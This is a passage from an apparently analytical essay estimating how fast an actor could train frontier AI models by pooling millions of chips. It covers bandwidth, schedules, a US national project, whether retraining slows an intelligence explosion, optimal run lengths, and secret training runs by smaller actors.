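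The sites would have to exchange gradients. With 16-million-token batches, the 20-trillion-parameter model needs 25 million steps, so finishing in three months allows about a third of a second per step. At 16 bits per number, a full copy of the gradient is 40 terabytes, and sending it in that time requires a connection of about a petabit (10^15 bits) per second. Batches of 94.4 million tokens would cut this to about 170 terabits per second. Also combining the sites' changes only every 32 steps, as in Min's DiLoCo experiments, would cut it further, to about 5 terabits per second. Nobody has shown that this works at such a scale without making the model worse. But unless something like it does, the connections between sites could limit the run long before the connections inside them do.

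Chips from different companies also use different software and networks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes just over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia, and most of the rest to Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. If the actor trained only on the Nvidia chips, it would have 10 million H100-equivalents and get 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. It could use the other chips to generate text or run experiments.

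An actor that would rather put its chips in one place has to build a data center. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, while 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. Installation alone can be faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

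Trial runs take time too. Developers usually work up to a large run through a series of smaller ones, to check that their methods still work as the model grows. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. More chips can shorten this stage only to a limited extent, because developers often need the result of one trial to decide what the next should be.

After pretraining, the actor needs three to six weeks for reinforcement learning, going by the earlier examples with 1,000 updates, and then has to test the model. A rough schedule might look like this:

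| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and connecting chips | 1 month | 4 months |
| Trial runs | 1 month | 3 months |
| Pretraining | 3 months | 7 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Testing | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | about 7 months | about 17 months |

The times for trial runs and testing are guesses. Some stages could overlap, since some engineers can run trials at one site while others connect the other sites. Even in the fast case, pretraining takes less than half of the total time, so halving the pretraining time would finish the model only six weeks sooner.

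### Taking chips from experiments and users

Most of the pooled chips would already have been in use. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Meta uses other chips to select advertisements and videos, and Google provides chips to its cloud customers. The five leading AI developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half the world's supply.

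Even within research and development, final training runs account for a small part of compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they calculated 12.3% and 22.6% from documents that the companies published when they went public. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, artificial training text and models that the companies never released. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

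An actor that moved every research chip into one run could therefore make the run up to ten times as large without pooling anything. If algorithms normally improve 3× a year, stopping all research for three months would leave them 24% less efficient than they would otherwise have been, which is a small loss next to a tenfold gain in compute. The greater danger is that the run is ruined by a bug or an unstable recipe, which experiments are meant to catch.

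A very large pool makes this trade easier. The actor could set aside a tenth of it for research, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and still have 13.5 million for the main training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million for all its work at the end of 2025, so the research program alone could have nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total. Lack of time would limit the actor's experiments well before lack of chips did.

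### An American national project

Berg and Ho estimate what a US project could train by the end of 2027 if the government consolidated private chips and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Their first estimate uses Apollo's peak share of US economic output, about 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in a 100-day run. Their second estimate extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and up to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They settle on 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

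That total is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, 27 million H100-equivalents would do about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly twice as much as the 15-million pool would do in three months.

Berg and Ho examine power more closely than any other bottleneck. A single site with all these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Judging by past projects, a power plant of over 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. But power companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give the project first claim on it or take power from existing plants. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before power. An actor that left pooled chips where they were would have even less trouble getting power, because those chips already have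 it.

They don't account for communication between chips. With 4-million-token batches, the efficient limit for a 100-day run is 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which the project would far exceed. With 16-million-token batches, the limit is 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP, and the project would be within it.

The estimate dates from July 2025, and chip production has since outpaced it. If the world's chip stock has grown 2.6× a year and 72% of it is in the United States, the US total passed 27 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026, over a year earlier than estimated. Taking the chips from their owners and users would still be the harder part.

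Berg and Ho think the whole project would put training compute about two years ahead of schedule, but that consolidation alone would gain only about one year. To get the one-year figure, they assume the project spends the same share of its compute on the largest run as developers do now, so pooling makes that run four or five times larger. On the same assumption, the 15-million pool gives a similar gain, because it is 8.6 times OpenAI's supply, which equals about 16 months of growth at 4.8× a year. The larger gains come from putting nearly every chip into one run, which an actor could do once but probably wouldn't want to keep doing.

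### Does retraining slow a takeoff?

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff because AI that can do AI research would find better algorithms, which would make the AI better at finding more. If this feedback loop keeps accelerating progress without any new chips, they call it a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past rates of progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns to research.

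If every new generation of AI needs a training run of several months, then neither a sudden gain in chips nor a clever algorithm can make AI more capable overnight. Eth and Davidson accept that training time is a bottleneck but think there are ways around it.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how much retraining would delay the acceleration of AI progress. It starts from an estimate that AI software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If AI also needs retraining, training time must halve as well for the whole cycle to run twice as fast. That requires a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally good model with half the compute in half the time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would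 otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

The sixth doubling is enough only if halving the compute halves the time. It does when chips are scarce, but at the parallelism ceiling, the largest feasible run grows with the square of its length. Halving the time then means cutting the compute to a quarter, which takes two doublings, so the total would be seven instead of six (or three instead of two in the aggressive scenario). Forethought warns that retraining could cause much more delay if developers can't spread training over enough chips. With present batch sizes, a pool of 15 million chips hasn't reached that limit.

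Forethought's spreadsheet models find a much longer delay. They start from an AI that can do all of AI research, trained with 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, at a time when algorithms become twice as efficient every month. (At 40% utilization, that run would take 29 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the stock expected for the end of 2026.) Afterwards, half of the training compute goes to research and half to continued training. The models calculate how many months pass before capabilities become infinite, which in practice means until some other limit stops them:

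| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheets' 100-day case, retraining roughly triples the length of the explosion, compared with a 20% increase in the simpler analysis. The simpler analysis assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when the explosion begins, whereas the spreadsheets start the explosion with a 100-day run. An actor that suddenly pooled chips for one giant run would be closer to the spreadsheet case.

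Those models may still give training times that are too short, because they add all later training to the same running total, as though the AI being trained could absorb any new algorithm partway through. The experiments on continued training suggest that it can't always do so.

The models also underestimate how fast AI could progress because they leave out improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better prompts, tools and reinforcement learning, and more efficient ways to run the same model. The actor could also use the pooled chips almost immediately to run more copies of an existing model. If that model were already good at AI research, the copies would speed up research months before the big run finished.

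Training smaller models could also avoid the delay, if Kaplan is right that the frontier doesn't require runs over 10^26 FLOP. With 16-million-token batches, a run of that size could use about 730,000 H100s efficiently and would take four days at 40% utilization. The pool of 15 million chips could do 20 such runs at once. Training would then no longer be the main limit on the speed of the feedback loop, and the time needed for trial runs, reinforcement learning and testing would matter more.

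Retraining is a good reason to expect months to pass between pooling the chips and getting whatever only a giant run can provide. It's a weaker reason to expect a slow feedback loop, because much recent progress has come from models that a pool of this size could train in days.

Slow growth in compute might be a more serious obstacle than a lack of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would make each step slower, perhaps by 50%, but that later steps would still be faster than earlier ones. The slowdown comes partly from having to write new training text for every new technique, whereas people have already written millions of pages about Transformers. According to the paper, a bigger concern is algorithms that help mainly at larger scales. If progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, that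 could very plausibly block the explosion altogether. Pooling gives an actor one large jump in compute, but after that its compute grows only as fast as new chips arrive, so pooling only postpones this problem.

### The best length when research speeds up

Faster research shortens the best run. With hardware still improving 1.35× a year, the 1/g rule gives these lengths:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length | Compute of the 15-million pool in that time (FLOP) | Efficient limit, 16-million-token batches (FLOP) |
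|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.6 months | 1.4 × 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| 10× | 4.6 months | 7.3 × 10^28 | 7.6 × 10^29 |
| 100× | 2.4 months | 3.9 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| 4,096× (doubling every month) | 6 weeks | 2.2 × 10^28 | 6.9 × 10^28 |

The last row uses the rate of progress from Forethought's spreadsheets. At that rate, a 100-day run would be more than twice the best length and would achieve only 61% of the effective compute that a six-week run could achieve by the same deadline.

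But faster research doesn't by itself shorten the minimum training time for a given model. With 16-million-token batches, the efficient minimum for the 2-trillion-parameter model is three and a half days, whether algorithms improve 3× or 100× a year. A discovery shortens that time only if it lets the model learn from less text, train efficiently with larger batches or work with fewer layers.

The two right-hand columns come closer together for this reason. A run one-sixth as long gets one-sixth of the compute from the pool, but the limit falls to 1/38 of its former value. At 3× a year, the limit is 19 times the compute the pool can supply. At a doubling every month, it is three times that compute, and a pool of 50 million H100-equivalents would exceed it. An actor at the limit should then train for up to twice as long as the 1/g rule suggests, or divide its chips among several runs.

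### A quarter of the chips for four times as long

An actor with a quarter of the pool, 3.75 million H100-equivalents, can do the same 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If both actors start on the same day with the same methods, the smaller one gets an equally good model nine months later. The gap would be narrower if batches couldn't exceed 4 million tokens, because the larger actor would need at least 4.6 months to do this run efficiently, while the smaller one could still use all of its chips.

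By the time the smaller actor finishes its run, the larger one may have finished a second. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year and the larger actor starts another three-month run in month nine. That run ends in month 12, at the same time as the smaller actor's, but with 2.3 times the effective compute.

Extra time can make up for about a fourfold shortage of chips, but not much more. If algorithms improve 3× a year and nothing else does, the best length for a training run is 10.9 months, a little under four times the pool's three months. OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025 would have needed 26 months to match the pool's run. OpenAI would have finished sooner, in month 20, by waiting nine months for better algorithms and then training for 11.

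For the same reason, a secret project has little to gain from training one model for many years. At 3× a year, a three-year run gets only a third of the effective compute that the same chips could provide in a 10.9-month run ending on the same date. Secret runs of up to about a year are a greater concern for governments and rivals.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Those chips probably went to many buyers. But if one project had gathered 660,000 and trained a model on them in secret for 10.9 months at 40% utilization, it would have done 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 22 times Grok 3's total and more than Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. By the end of the run, the model's algorithms would be 2.7 times less efficient than the newest ones, but the model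 would still be close to the frontier. A rule that limited the number of chips per run but not total compute would let developers openly make up for having fewer chips by training longer.

If factories kept making chips during a pause in training, for example under an international agreement, the next training run could be shorter. If the stock grew 2.6× during a one-year pause, the actor with a quarter of the pool would end it with almost 10 million H100-equivalents and could do the 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 4.6 months instead of 12. If research had also continued to make algorithms 3× more efficient each year, it could train an equally capable model in about six weeks. Other governments would have much less time to react than before the pause.

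A developer with a half-finished run would have to choose between resuming it and starting over. By the earlier rule for restarting, if algorithms improve 3× a year, starting over becomes better than resuming after a pause of 7.6 months. If the run were three quarters complete, the pause would have to last 15 months. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the developer could load the saved weights and continue from where the run stopped.
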